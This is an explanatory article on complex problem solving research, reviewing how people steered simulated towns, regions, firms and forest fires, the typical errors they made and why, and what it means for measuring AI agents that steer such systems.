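# Measuring how well AI agents steer complex dynamic systems: lessons from complex problem solving research

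## Complex dynamic systems and the simulations used to study people steering them

Complex problem solving means pursuing goals in a situation that has many linked variables, changes over time and is only partly visible. Mayors do this, as do managers of firms and fisheries. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used microworlds to study how people cope with such situations. A microworld is a computer simulation of a town, firm or region that a participant steers in an experiment. More recently, researchers have had AI systems steer these simulations instead of people.

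A small example shows most of what makes complex dynamic systems hard to steer. Suppose a town in a dry region lives off its cattle. The ground beneath it holds 1,000 units of water. Rain adds 100 units a year and the town's 1,000 cattle drink 100, so the level stays constant. Then the council drills new wells. Water no longer limits the herd, which starts to grow by 10 percent a year. After five years the town has about 1,600 cattle, and the ground still holds 83 percent of its water. After eight years it holds more than half. In the twelfth year the wells run dry, and the town has some 3,000 cattle but only enough rain for 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern comes from a real microworld. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes a simulated region called Moro, where heavy use of wells and overgrazing lead to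 disasters that build up very slowly.

The groundwater and the herd are stocks, quantities that accumulate. Rain and pumping are flows, the rates that fill and drain a stock. The herd also contains a feedback loop, in which a quantity affects its own rate of change, because more cattle bear more calves. Thirst counteracts this growth, but only once the water has almost gone. Falling groundwater is a side effect of the wells, a change in a variable the council did not mean to change. The town also faces two kinds of delay. The wells run dry years after they are drilled, and although the water starts to fall in the first year, nobody notices unless somebody measures it. The herd also undergoes autonomous change, which happens without any intervention, since the cattle breed even when the council does nothing.

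Stocks and flows are easy to confuse, with serious results. Suppose the council becomes alarmed after five years and forbids the herd to grow any further. The 1,600 cattle still drink about 60 units a year more than the rain supplies, and the wells run dry between thirteen and fourteen years later. To stop the water from falling further, the council would have to shrink the herd back to 1,000.

The same ideas fit into two equations, which Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, uses as a model of a laboratory task. The participant sets two inputs, A and B, and watches two outputs, Y and Z. The experimenter keeps the links between them hidden:

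Y(t+1) = 2·A(t)

Z(t+1) = 3·A(t) − 2·B(t) + 0.5·Y(t) + 0.9·Z(t)

Input A has its main effect on Z and a smaller side effect on Y. One period later, some of that side effect carries over from Y to Z. Z also depends on its own previous value and, with nothing else acting on it, shrinks by a tenth each period. Funke calls this "eigendynamic", and it is a case of autonomous change. If every variable starts at zero and a participant sets A to 10 for one period, then returns it to zero, Z rises to 30 and then to 37 before it begins to fall. It therefore peaks after the participant has stopped acting. A participant who sees Z at 30 and wants it at zero in the next period needs to set B to 18.5, which offsets both Z's remaining value and the delayed effect through Y. One who allows only for Z's own decay would set B to 13.5 and find Z at 10.

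### Five attributes of a complex problem

*Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) lists five attributes that researchers usually ascribe to complex problems, and the town with the wells has all of them.

| Attribute | Example from the town | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (many variables) | Cattle, pasture, water, crops, money and disease all matter at once | Reduce a mass of information to what counts |
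| Connectivity (links between variables) | A new well enlarges the herd, and the herd wears down the pasture | Anticipate side effects |
| Dynamics (change over time) | The herd grows while the council debates | Predict developments and plan for the long term |
| Intransparency (partly hidden state) | Nobody can see the groundwater level from the street | Collect information systematically |
| Polytely (several conflicting goals) | More cattle now means less water in ten years | Set priorities and strike a balance |

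Funke finds two items on this list, complexity and connectivity, hard to tell apart. He prefers to speak only of connectivity, because the number of variables is a poor definition of complexity. Two microworlds that Dörner and Güss used also suggest that difficulty doesn't scale with the number of variables. One is a chocolate company with more than 1,000 simulated variables, where participants mostly struggle with too much information. The other is a forest-fire simulation with 30 variables, which lasts about fifteen minutes and is hard because fires break out in unknown places and spread fast.

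Funke also points out that only connectivity and dynamics belong to the simulated system itself. The experimenter decides how much of the system's state participants can see and which goals to give them. Two laboratories can therefore run the same program but set quite different tasks, so a score is hard to interpret without a record of what participants saw and were told to do.

### From puzzles to microworlds

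Until the early 1970s, psychologists mostly studied problem solving with puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a person moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Funke and Frensch (1995) explain in *Complex problem solving research in North America and Europe* that such puzzles were useful for research because they were new to the participants, took little time and had a clear best solution, and because the experimenter could follow every step. Researchers assumed that the thinking involved was representative of thinking about real problems.

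During the 1970s many of them stopped believing this. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) cites critics who found the puzzles too simple, fully transparent and static, unlike economic and political problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, all the discs are visible and stay put until somebody moves them. Intelligence tests had also predicted performance outside academic settings less well than researchers had hoped. Researchers could act on the criticism because computers had become good enough to simulate a changing system in a laboratory.

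According to Funke and Frensch, North American researchers largely gave up on a general theory of problem solving and studied expertise in separate fields such as physics, chess and writing. European researchers kept studying problem solving in general, and built artificial worlds that were new to every participant. Funke (1991), in *Solving Complex Problems*, mentions participants who ran a small town or a shop, worked as engineers in a developing country, or piloted a craft to the moon.

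In a microworld session, the participant reads the instructions, takes on a role, looks for information and makes decisions. The computer works out the consequences, adds any events the programmers have planned, and presents the changed situation. The participant then decides again, and the cycle repeats. One complete pass through the simulation is a run. The program logs every step, which gives the method an advantage over studying real disasters. An investigator working backwards from a wrecked reactor already knows the outcome, so the fatal error tends to look obvious. Dörner and Güss also note that sound decisions sometimes end badly. In a microworld, the observer can record decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out, and can start a hundred people from the same position.

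Two European psychologists started this work with nearly opposite aims. Dietrich Dörner, in Germany, built rich scenarios to study how thinking, emotion and motivation work together under pressure. The best known is the town of Lohhausen, which has more than 2,000 variables. Donald Broadbent, in Britain, preferred small control tasks, such as running a sugar factory. In a 1977 study that Buchner describes, Broadbent's participants managed a city transport system consisting of two simultaneous linear equations. They could change the interval between buses and the parking fees to influence how many people rode each bus and how much parking space was free. Broadbent kept the system simple so that he could analyse the psychological processes involved. His participants controlled it satisfactorily but could not answer questions about how it worked. This was an early sign that steering performance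 and the ability to explain the system should be measured separately.

Both large scenarios and small systems of equations have drawbacks. Large scenarios are mathematically intractable, and even the researchers who use them do not know many of their properties. Buchner remarks that using such a task repeatedly does not solve that problem. In many of these scenarios nobody knows the best possible result, so it is unclear how far any participant fell short of it. With two equations an experimenter can calculate the best result exactly, but it is hard to generalize from such a system to the work of a town council. Making a simulation realistic does not by itself justify generalizing from it either. Funke and Frensch quote the psychologist Earl Hunt, who observed that geneticists have a theory for generalizing from fruit flies to human beings, while cognitive psychologists have none for generalizing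 from behaviour in games to behaviour elsewhere.

The American psychologist Ward Edwards distinguished static decisions from dynamic ones in 1962, before either programme began. Dynamic decision making now usually means making a series of decisions in which earlier ones change the situation in which later ones are made. Edwards also allowed for changes that happen independently of the decisions, and in a passage that Dörner and Funke reprint, he located the difficulty in "an environment which changes while you collect information about it". The conference review *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* treats "complex problem solving" and "dynamic decision making" as interchangeable, with the first as the European and especially German term and the second as the one used in English-language work.

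### Two definitions, twenty-two years apart

Frensch and Funke (1995) defined complex problem solving as overcoming the barriers between a given state and a desired goal state through a series of mental or practical steps. The given state, goal state and barriers are complex, change while the person works on the problem, and are intransparent, meaning that the solver does not know their exact properties at the outset. Solving the problem draws on the person's knowledge and their cognitive, emotional, personal and social abilities.

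In their commentary, Funke and Frensch call this a "gap" definition. A task is a complex problem only for someone who is some distance from solving it, so the same task may be a problem for one person and routine for another. For example, Buchner reports an experiment in which the psychologist Jens Beckmann gave all participants the same system of linear equations. Some were shown an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges, and others a cherry tree whose water, light and warmth they could regulate. The participants with the machine learned how the system behaved, but those with the tree learned nothing, presumably because they held on to what they already believed about trees.

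There is also evidence for the emotional part of the definition. In 1983, Hesse, Spies and Lüer asked participants to contain an epidemic in a small town. They told some participants that the disease was smallpox and others that it was influenza, but used the same simulation for both groups. According to Buchner, the smallpox group was more involved, took more time and controlled the disease better.

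The second definition comes from Dörner and Funke's first joint paper. They had disagreed about the subject for more than forty years, and published the paper partly in protest against tests built from small systems that a single strategy can solve. They describe complex problem solving as "a collection of self-regulated psychological processes and activities" that people need in dynamic environments to reach ill-defined goals they cannot reach by routine. It requires creative combinations of knowledge and a broad set of strategies. Solutions tend to be bricolage, improvised from what is at hand, and are seldom optimal. Emotion and motivation matter most when the stakes are high, and the work usually requires a lot of knowledge and several people.

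The newer definition shifts the emphasis from the situation to the solver. Its main additions, by its authors' own account, are self-regulation, creativity, improvised solutions and high stakes. It omits intransparency, which the older definition explicitly includes, although the problems themselves still involve it. The newer definition is closer to the daily work of a minister or a plant manager, but it is harder to use as a test of whether a task qualifies, since an experimenter can check that a variable is hidden more easily than that a solution was creative. The older definition is therefore more useful for measurement, provided that the route to a result, including detours and errors, gets as much attention as the result, as the later authors insist.

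Both definitions are about people. An LLM agent is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses actions and receives their results. Whether it has anything that deserves to be called emotion or motivation is an open question, but an evaluation doesn't need to settle it, because the simulation has the same hidden variables, delays and conflicting goals whoever is steering. The idea of a gap applies more directly to LLM agents. If a model's training text described a microworld, the model may have already learned the structure that the experimenter meant to hide, and the task could be closer to routine for it.

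### What would count as steering well

Suppose an examiner scores councils by the size of the herd after five years. The council that drilled the wells scores about 1,600 and one that left the wells alone scores 1,000, but seven years later the first council has no water. The examiner could score the groundwater too, but then a council that sold all its cattle would score highest. Luck also affects the score, because a reckless council may happen to govern through a wet decade.

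The examiner lacks what psychologists call reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives similar results when someone repeats it. If the same agent ends one run with a thriving town and the next with a desert, a single run is poor evidence about the agent. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation and use of a score. Even if an agent did well in the simulated town every time, that alone would not justify letting it manage a real water supply.

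The final herd count alone is therefore not enough to judge performance. An examiner might also want the state of every stock at the end, the information the agent asked for and ignored, the results of repeated runs, and the outcome for the same town when the council does nothing. Which of these must an examiner observe, and for how long, to judge whether a person or an AI agent steers well?

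## What people did when they governed simulated towns and regions

Tanaland, Lohhausen and Moro, three simulations by Dörner's group, can help evaluators decide what to observe and for how long. In each, one person manages a whole community for years of simulated time. The researchers recorded the person's questions and decisions as well as what happened to the community.

### Tanaland

Tanaland, a fictional region in Africa, was the first simulation of this kind published in Germany. According to Funke's *Komplexes Problemlösen* (1986), its inhabitants are the Tupi, who grow crops, and the Moro, who keep cattle and sheep. Just over 50 variables describe the people, animals and plants, and many feedback loops connect them. A later overview by Funke, also titled *Komplexes Problemlösen*, gives the number of variables as 54.

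The participants were twelve students with a mean IQ of 122, a score that only about 7 percent of people exceed. Each played an agricultural and technical adviser whose job was to improve the inhabitants' living conditions. Almost all wrecked a system that had been stable at the start, and many caused catastrophes.

One participant improved medical care and the food supply, and at first the region did well, with births and life expectancy rising. But the food supply grew by steady amounts while the population grew exponentially, so the population outgrew the food and a famine followed. Such a policy can look like a success for years. Suppose 1,000 people have food for 1,200, the harvest grows each year by enough to feed another 40, and the population grows by 4 percent a year. After five years there is spare food for 183 people, after ten years for 120, and after fifteen years there is none.

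The advisers were strongly involved and took more and more measures as time went on, but many of them came to concentrate on a few favourite problems. Dörner and his colleagues thought participants were weakest at dealing with developments over time and with the links between variables. They attributed the failures to a lack of mental tools for very complex systems, rather than a lack of knowledge. The claim reached the newspapers, and in 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* asked whether environmental and economic policy were too much for the minds of voters and politicians.

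An experiment with twelve students and one invented region is weak evidence about voters and politicians, but it does show that the participants' own measures did the damage. Tanaland was stable at the start, so an adviser who changed nothing would have left it in better condition than nearly all the participants did. Doing nothing is an example of a reference policy, a fixed decision rule against which an examiner can compare a participant. It is useful for that comparison, though unattractive as a policy for somebody whose job is to improve people's lives.

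### The objections of 1978

In their 1978 report on Tanaland, *Über das Problemlösen in sehr komplexen Realitätsbereichen*, Dörner and his colleague Franz Reither anticipated four objections and answered them. Funke summarises the objections and answers.

The most serious objection was that the result is trivial, since researchers invent a system that participants only partly know and then find that they can't cope with it. Dörner and Reither replied that people who deal with political, economic or ecological problems are typically in this position. Funke notes that this reply holds only if the simulation is close to reality, and he doubts that the researchers had established that. The reply also doesn't account for the designer's influence on the result. The designer decides how fast the population grows and how much grazing the land can bear, so a high failure rate may reflect a fragile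 region as much as poor thinking. And if nearly everyone fails, the task is of little use for telling who steers better.

A second objection was that real decision makers know more about their field than students do. Dörner and Reither answered that people often decide without such knowledge, or acquire it only once they are in the job. That describes many new ministers, but it fits an agronomist with twenty years in the region less well. Reither later asked experienced aid workers to govern a similar simulated region called Dagu.

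Dörner and Reither accepted the third point, that groups usually make decisions of this kind, but they still wanted to know how individuals decide, because individuals bring their habits into the group. They answered the remark that simulation games are about results as well as process by saying that the process of deciding interested them most. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't fit well with Tanaland's reputation, which rests on a result, the participants' ruin of the region.

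In 1975, an audience member put the main objection to Dörner, asking whether the task had required participants to process more data at once than they could. Dörner agreed that it had, and said the remedy was to teach people better strategies for abstracting and for reducing the data to what they needed. Experiments can test whether anyone copes with a system of this kind and whether teaching helps. His next simulation, which was far larger, supplied evidence on both questions.

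### Lohhausen

*Die Logik des Misslingens*, Dörner's book on these experiments, uses chapter headings that call the fate of Tanaland "lamentable" and that of Lohhausen "not quite so lamentable". Lohhausen is a small German town with a bank, shops, a school and a town-owned watch factory, which is the largest employer. Forty-eight participants each governed the town as mayor for ten simulated years, with powers that no real mayor has.

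The experimenters deliberately kept the goal vague. Buchner reports that they asked the mayors only to make sure that the town would prosper in the future. They also gave the mayors many problems, large and small. In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture on the project, Dörner (1983) mentions high youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles. The mayors received no list of options, so they had to think of their own.

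The mayors used the computer only through an experimenter, who typed in their decisions and answered their questions as generally or specifically as they were asked. A mayor would get a number by asking how many families were looking for a flat, but only a general reply by asking how the housing situation was. Two mayors could therefore have very different pictures of the same town in the same month.

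The experimenters worked from a manual. *Lohhausen* (Funke, 2010) preserves it from a decaying copy, along with a printout of the program from 1978. The manual covers subjects including the bank, the factory, kindergartens, tourism and the railway. For many possible measures, it gives a price, a waiting time and the exact change to enter in the program. The following examples are from its lists, with prices in German marks.

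| Measure | Cost | Waiting time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a dwelling | 50,000 to 250,000, depending on size | 18 months | One more dwelling to let |
| Change rents or the price of watches | None | None | Takes effect at once |
| Create a job for a skilled worker in the factory | 30,000 | 6 months | One more vacancy |
| Develop quartz wristwatches | 2.2 million, plus two engineers' pay | 12 months | Lasting rise of 200 in the demand for watches |
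| Commission market research | 300,000 | 6 months | An estimate of demand to within 10 percent |
| Hire management consultants for the factory | 500,000 | 6 months | A letter of advice, and an estimate of demand to within 30 percent |
| Appeal to the workforce to try harder | None | None | Productivity up 5 percent for three months, then less with each further appeal |

By the sixth appeal the workers no longer respond at all. Advertising is harder to judge because its effect rises before it falls. A permanent campaign does nothing in its first month, reaches full strength in the third, and from the ninth month on brings in only half as much extra demand, although the payments continue. Mayors would cancel the campaign if they judged it after one month and overrate it if they judged it after five.

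Information also costs money, and the more expensive source is the less precise one. The consultants, a firm called "pro profit", send the factory a letter signed by H. Raffke, a name that suggests greed to a German reader. They recommend doubling the staff of four departments, cutting the factory's taxes and reducing its stock of raw materials. The experimenter was prepared to tell mayors who asked why the stock was so large that a previous mayor had bought heavily when a special offer lowered the usual price of 55 marks a unit to 48, and that the price had then settled at 50. The factory can resell the material for only 40.

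Accounts of the experiment differ on how many hours each participant spent as mayor. Buchner reports eight two-hour sessions, or sixteen hours in total, while other descriptions give a total of ten hours. Dörner's own charts show eight sessions covering 120 simulated months, so the number of sessions is fairly certain, but sources still disagree about their length. If a mayor spread the months evenly, each session covered fifteen months. A new dwelling takes eighteen months, so mayors who did this could not see the result of a housing decision until a later session, and they never saw it if they ordered the dwelling in the last eighteen months of the simulation.

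The researchers combined objective and subjective measures of success into a single quality score and compared the twelve best mayors with the twelve worst. Critics later attacked the decision to combine the measures. Funke reports that the finances of the town, the bank and the factory developed less favourably under the worst mayors, as did production, sales, population and unemployment. People who knew the program well reached higher values on some variables than the best mayors did, although Funke questions whether higher is always better.

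This comparison alone does not answer the charge of triviality. Sorting people by a score guarantees that the top group does better on the measures that make up the score, and even 48 people acting at random would have had a best and a worst dozen. The differences in how the two groups worked are more informative.

According to Dörner, the successful mayors and the others asked questions in much the same way at first. Later the successful mayors asked fewer but more detailed questions, and they tended to repeat the answers in their own words. For example, a mayor who was told that 353 apprentices had no training place might reply that 353 school leavers were without one. Successful mayors stayed with a subject for longer and returned to it after a digression, while the others moved quickly between subjects or became absorbed in a detail. Successful mayors also stopped more often to think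 about how they were working.

The weaker mayors made fewer decisions, both overall and for each goal, and their decisions were often unrelated. Successful mayors made decisions that supported one another. For example, one who wanted to end the housing shortage would also take measures to finance the building programme. Successful mayors also waited until the end of a session to make their decisions, after they had asked questions and thought, and the areas they made decisions in changed only moderately between sessions. Dörner traces this steadiness to the start of the task. "Make the town prosper" is too vague a goal to plan for, so the successful mayors worked out what they wanted it to mean. The others dealt with whatever grievance was most conspicuous and dropped it when a more conspicuous one appeared.

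Poor performers were significantly more likely to become aggressive or try to escape the task. Dörner gives examples from several of his simulations. One person threatened to execute workers for sabotage when factory output fell. Others dismissed workers en masse to punish them, or turned a village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire. Among those who tried to escape, some developed headaches, overslept or forgot their appointments, and some preferred to debate the purpose of the experiment with the person running it.

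Dörner concluded that these features of the mayors' thinking caused their success or failure, but his evidence does not establish this. He compared the extremes, as he says himself, to make the contrast vivid. He left out the 24 mayors in between, so the typical difference between a better and a worse mayor was probably smaller. The causation could also run the other way. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, points out that the experimenter can control only the starting values of a complex microworld. After the first decision each participant follows a separate path, and by year six a struggling mayor has more emergencies to jump between, and more reason to lose patience, than a mayor whose factory is making money.

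The mayors' self-confidence and their answers to a questionnaire about how they controlled their own thinking correlated substantially with the quality score, but the researchers measured both after the simulation. Buchner reports that Funke compared questionnaires completed before and after such a task and found much larger correlations for the later ones. People's later answers apparently reflected their memory of how well they had done. Self-confidence may also have helped the mayors because they had to get all their information from another person.

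### The training experiment

Lohhausen also tested the effect of training experimentally, though readers have often overlooked this. Funke suspects that the training result attracted less attention because it was far less striking than the low correlations between intelligence and performance in the same study. The researchers divided the mayors into three groups. The strategy group learned concepts such as positive and negative feedback and critical variables, and heard why it helps to formulate goals and set priorities. The tactics group learned a fixed decision procedure, a form of utility analysis that scores each option against a set of weighted goals. The control group received vague instruction in creative thinking.

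Afterwards, the strategy and tactics groups rated their training as moderately helpful, while the control group found its own of very little use. Dörner had said in 1975 that the answer to overload was to teach better strategies, but the three groups did not differ in how well they governed the town. He later concluded that the training had taught people to talk more fluently about complex systems without helping them to steer one. Broadbent's participants, in contrast, had steered well but could not explain the system.

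The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it does not prove that such training is useless. If the groups were equal in size, each had 16 members. A comparison between two groups of 16 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about one standard deviation, which would be a remarkable effect for a short course. The ratings show that people can find a method helpful even when there is no detectable improvement in their results. An examiner should therefore give little weight to what participants think of their own method, or to how well they can describe it.

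### Moro

Moro is a separate simulation from Tanaland, though it shares its name with Tanaland's herders. Dörner and Güss describe its people as a semi-nomadic tribe in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and Buchner adds that the tribe is fictitious. The participant plays an aid adviser who has to improve the lives of about 500 people over 20 simulated years. Participants can ask about the region's condition and then drill wells, fight the tsetse flies that spread disease among the cattle, pay for medical care, or buy and sell animals and crops.

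Published counts of Moro's variables range from 49 to 65, and Funke's overview gives "more than 40" for several related programs. Researchers have adapted Moro more than once, so the counts may differ partly because they describe different versions and partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Reports of Moro scores should therefore name the version used.

The collapse Moro is known for begins with new wells, as it did in the dry town with its cattle. The herd is small and the pasture dry, so the adviser drills deep wells to water the land. More grass grows and the herd increases. If the adviser also fights the tsetse fly, fewer animals die and the herd increases faster. The people have more milk, meat and money. With better food and medical care, fewer of them die, so the population grows and comes to depend on the larger herd.

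The pasture cannot regrow fast enough to feed the herd, because grass grows back from the grass that is left. Once the cattle eat more than a year's growth, the next year's growth is smaller too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pasture holds 100 units of grass and regrows by a fifth of its stock each year. A herd that eats 20 units a year can graze there forever. A herd that eats 24 units reduces the stock to 96 units after one year and about 70 after five, and the grass runs out in the tenth. That herd is only a fifth too large and stays the same size, whereas the herd in Moro grows.

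At this point the adviser sees hungry cattle and drills more wells, because that worked before. The new wells bring more grass for a time, so the herd survives and overgrazes the land for longer, but they also drain the groundwater. When the wells run dry, the irrigated pasture dries out and the cattle soon die of hunger and thirst. The people, whose numbers have grown since the start, lose the herd they live on.

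Dörner and Güss set out to describe errors and did not count how often each one occurs, so this sequence may not be the average result. It follows readily from the way the simulation links its variables. Each step looks reasonable to an adviser who watches only the herd and the people, since both do well for years. The first warning sign is in the groundwater, as it was in the dry town.

Limiting the herd early would prevent most of the damage. But it means selling healthy animals while there is still grass for them, and for several years an adviser who does this has fewer cattle than one whose policy leads to the collapse.

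## The typical errors and why people make them

An adviser in Moro who drills more wells for a hungry herd is repeating a plan that worked before. Dörner and Güss saw a team do the same while running a chocolate company, and they describe 24 errors from three simulations. The errors are easy to recognise, but it is harder to establish why people make them. The causes matter because a remedy for forgetfulness won't help somebody who is avoiding bad news.

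### Three simulations and 24 errors

In ChocoFine, the participant runs a chocolate company in Vienna for 12 to 24 simulated months. The company makes eight kinds of chocolate on six machines and sells them in 23 districts against five competitors. In WinFire, the forest-fire simulation, the participant is a fire chief who sends trucks and helicopters to protect towns and forest. The third simulation is Moro.

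The participants included 75 German and Austrian managers on training courses, who worked on ChocoFine, Moro or both. They also included 535 students from Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States, who fought the fires alone while thinking aloud, and another 114 German and American students, who governed Moro alone. Dörner and Güss watched, took notes and sorted the errors by six steps of problem solving.

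| Step | Errors |
|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | Denying an unwelcome fact; reusing a plan that once worked; treating the present state as permanent; overlooking details |
| Defining goals | Setting goals that suit only the present state; letting a private goal take over |
| Gathering information | Burrowing into detail; misreading figures; ignoring findings that contradict a team's decision |
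| Predicting | Generalising too far; not looking for causes; ignoring links between variables; blaming the wrong cause; oversimplifying; copying somebody whose situation is different |
| Planning and acting | Following a fixed procedure; making drastic decisions; putting decisions off; planning too much; planning too little; attending to one problem only; giving way to keep the peace in a team |
| Evaluating | Overconfidence; acting without checking the result |

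Dörner and Güss compare their approach to an ethnographer's. They give one example of each error and explain why they consider it an error, but they don't count the errors or compare groups of participants. Only four of the 24 examples come from the fire simulation, although it had by far the most participants. Most of the others come from teams rather than from students, who worked alone, so the list largely describes managers on training courses. That weakens the old objection that only inexperienced students fail at such tasks. But Dörner and Güss report no test of whether other observers would classify the behaviour the same way.

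### The errors step by step

At the start of WinFire nothing is burning, and participants commonly decided to wait until something was, although they could see in an earlier practice game that the trucks are slow and fires spread quickly. They treated the present state as permanent and lost the time they needed to spread their trucks and helicopters over the forest. The chocolate team that reused an old plan had first correctly worked out that it had too few orders and taken measures that raised sales. When sales of one product later fell, the team repeated these measures, but they failed because this time the company had too few sales representatives. Nobody had looked for a different cause since, as one member put it, they knew how sales worked.

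People also judge goals by the system's present state. One team in Moro considered enlarging the pasture, found that there was enough for the cattle it had, and dropped the idea without asking how many cattle there would be later. Side effects often escape notice for a similar reason. *Notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's summary of Dörner's book, gives the example of someone who wants to stop insects from eating the crops but may forget that they also want the local ecosystem to survive while it is still healthy.

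A vague goal leads to another error, attending to whichever complaint is loudest, as the weaker mayors of Lohhausen did. Dörner calls this "Reparaturdienstverhalten", or repair-service behaviour, a name that does not appear among the 24 errors. Moro makes this error tempting because the experimenter reads out complaints and alarm messages when conditions get worse, while an adviser normally has to ask for the groundwater level.

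Some groups spent too long gathering detailed information. They had three hours to govern Moro for 24 simulated months and made no decisions in the first 90 minutes. Another team asked for the right figure but misinterpreted it. After the team sprayed insecticide against the tsetse fly, the fly count went from about 30,000 one year to 30,500 the next. The team concluded that spraying was useless and stopped, after which the flies multiplied and the cattle suffered catastrophic losses. It had compared the new count with the previous year's instead of with the number of flies there would have been without spraying.

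One team wrongly predicted how its cattle herd would grow because it treated the growth rate as fixed. It reasoned that 1,000 cattle growing by 25 percent a year would produce 250 more, while people slaughtered only 150, so 1,000 would be enough. It sold the rest and at first made good money. But a herd of young animals does not breed, sleeping sickness kills some cattle, and a growing population eats more beef. The herd shrank steeply, and the team had to buy cattle at great expense to reach the roughly 2,800 it needed.

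Errors in planning and acting often come in opposite pairs. One fire chief gave all his attention to a single fire while two other fires grew and threatened the towns. Dörner and Funke list the opposite error among common failures and call it "thematic vagabonding", or jumping from topic to topic without finishing any. Similarly, one chocolate team drew up a detailed long-term strategy that it could not adapt to events, while a team in Moro drilled wells and sprayed insecticide without discussing its goals.

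Finally, people act without checking the result. Dörner and Güss call this ballistic action, because nobody can steer a cannonball after firing it. One team in Moro spent a lot of money on nutrition specialists to change what the people ate. The campaign worked so well that the team could have sold more cattle. But the team moved on to other problems without checking the effect.

An observer has to know the situation before calling an action an error such as "planning too little". Hermida and Güss (2024) point out in *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training* that a fire chief may be right to act quickly with little planning when a fire approaches a town, while the head of the chocolate company may need to take time to plan a response to competitors.

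### Which errors go with poor results

Researchers have since counted some of these errors and compared the counts with how well people performed. In *Strategies, tactics, and errors in dynamic decision making in an Asian sample* (2015), Güss, Tuason and Orduña had 103 students in the Philippines play the same eleven-minute fire scenario twice. Two observers sat behind each student and counted four kinds of error. If nobody intervenes, 45 percent of the forest survives. When the students played, 50 percent survived on the first run and 63 percent on the second.

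On the second run, students who attended to one fire at a time tended to save less forest (a correlation of −0.47). Mistakes in giving commands were more weakly correlated with the result (−0.25), and the total number of commands was barely correlated with it (0.11). On the first run, none of the errors predicted the result, probably because most students did about equally badly. Seventy percent of them saved between 41 and 49 percent of the forest, which is close to what doing nothing achieves.

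Students who more often sent a distant truck when a nearer one was free had, if anything, slightly better results, although the researchers counted this as an error. These students also tended to send more trucks to each new fire, which may have made up for the extra distance.

Hermida and Güss tested whether knowing about the errors helps. They randomly assigned American students to a ten-minute lesson on 16 of the errors or to no lesson. In WinFire, the median share of the forest saved was 97 percent with the lesson and 84 percent without it. In ChocoFine, the average final capital was $1.27 million with the lesson and $0.96 million without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). In both simulations, participants who changed their approach more often did better.

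One of their measures shows how hard it is to score errors. To capture both hesitation and rash action in WinFire, they calculated how far each person's early use of commands was from the average and counted a large distance in either direction as an error. The trained group was much further from the average than the untrained group, so it made more errors by this rule, but it saved more forest.

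### Protecting a feeling of competence

Dörner and Güss propose that people make these errors to protect a feeling of competence, the sense of being able to cope, rather than because the tasks are beyond them intellectually. Their explanation comes from PSI-theory, a computational model of how motives, emotions and thinking interact. The model represents three human needs, for competence, certainty and belonging to a group, as tanks that fill and drain. Success fills the competence tank, while failure, surprises and disapproval drain it.

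As the tank drains, the person becomes more aroused and concentrates on whatever might restore the feeling. They think faster and in less detail, so only the strongest associations come to mind and they overlook long-term consequences. They then do something that brings quick relief, even if it makes the problem worse, such as collecting more figures, retreating into a part of the problem that feels manageable, dismissing bad news or taking a bold decision. On this view, the nutrition team avoided checking whether its campaign had worked because it might have found that it hadn't, and the groups that spent 90 minutes on figures were putting off decisions that could prove wrong.

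Dörner calls the collapse of careful thinking under such pressure the emergency reaction of the intellectual system. Dörner and Funke divide it into three parts. First, people reflect less on what they are doing, form fewer intentions and think in stereotypes. Second, they act faster, take more risks, break more rules and try to escape the situation. Third, their hypotheses become sweeping, and they test them less often.

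The theory fits the cases, but it may be too flexible. Dörner and Güss name competence as a cause, alone or together with certainty, for 16 of the 24 errors, and they regard certainty and belonging as sources of competence too. They use competence to explain both endless preparation and bold action, so the theory needs to specify in advance which one will occur. They inferred the motives from what people said and did, and left measuring arousal and feelings of competence to future research.

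A transcript from WinFire shows how uncertain such inferences are. *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving* (Güss, Burger and Dörner, 2017) quotes an American fire chief who says "water thing is making me mad" and, as the forest burns, that he is in big trouble. The paper interprets this as an unmet need for competence that makes his thinking coarser. But he also says repeatedly that he doesn't know how the helicopters pick up water, so we can't tell whether his anger hurt his performance or came from not knowing how to work the controls.

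A 1991 experiment by Dörner and Pfeifer, described by Güss and colleagues, comes closer to a test. Twenty people fought simulated fires under stressful noise and another 20 did so without it. Stress changed how people worked, as the stressed group gave more orders to single units and fewer to several at once, but the two groups' results did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore offers no evidence that stress made people fail, though with only 20 people in each group it could have missed moderate harm.

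Researchers also disagree about whether the errors cause failure or result from it. In 1994 the psychologist Anders Jansson argued from experiments with Moro that maladaptive behaviour leads to poor control of the system and does not merely result from it. *Strategies and maladaptive behaviours in complex dynamic decision making*, a thesis that makes the same argument, reports that people who did badly had received the same kind and amount of information as those who did better. In *Some Pathologies in the Study of Pathologies*, Funke (1995) objected that the behaviours were poorly defined, that participants had already seen some of their results when they showed these behaviours, and that nobody had measured what participants knew about the system. Equal information does not answer the last objection, because two people can understand the same figures differently.

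### Simpler explanations

Limited memory could explain several errors without reference to motives. *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* points out that people who want to learn from an outcome must recall the situations and actions that may have produced it. An adviser in Moro who has started a dozen measures over several years may have forgotten one. Memory is a poorer explanation for the error of the chocolate team that advertised how modern its products were. The team paid for market research and learned that customers did not much care about this, but it kept the same advertising although it had the finding in front of it.

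Missing knowledge explains the herd of 1,000 well, since a team that doesn't know young cattle have no calves will get the sum wrong however calm it is. Experience also seems to help. Donovan, Güss and Naslund (2015), in *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, mention preliminary studies of ChocoFine with 150 Americans. Business owners ended with the most money, followed by business students and then psychology students, although profits fell in all three groups. But business owners may also feel more competent running a company, so this ranking does not separate the two explanations.

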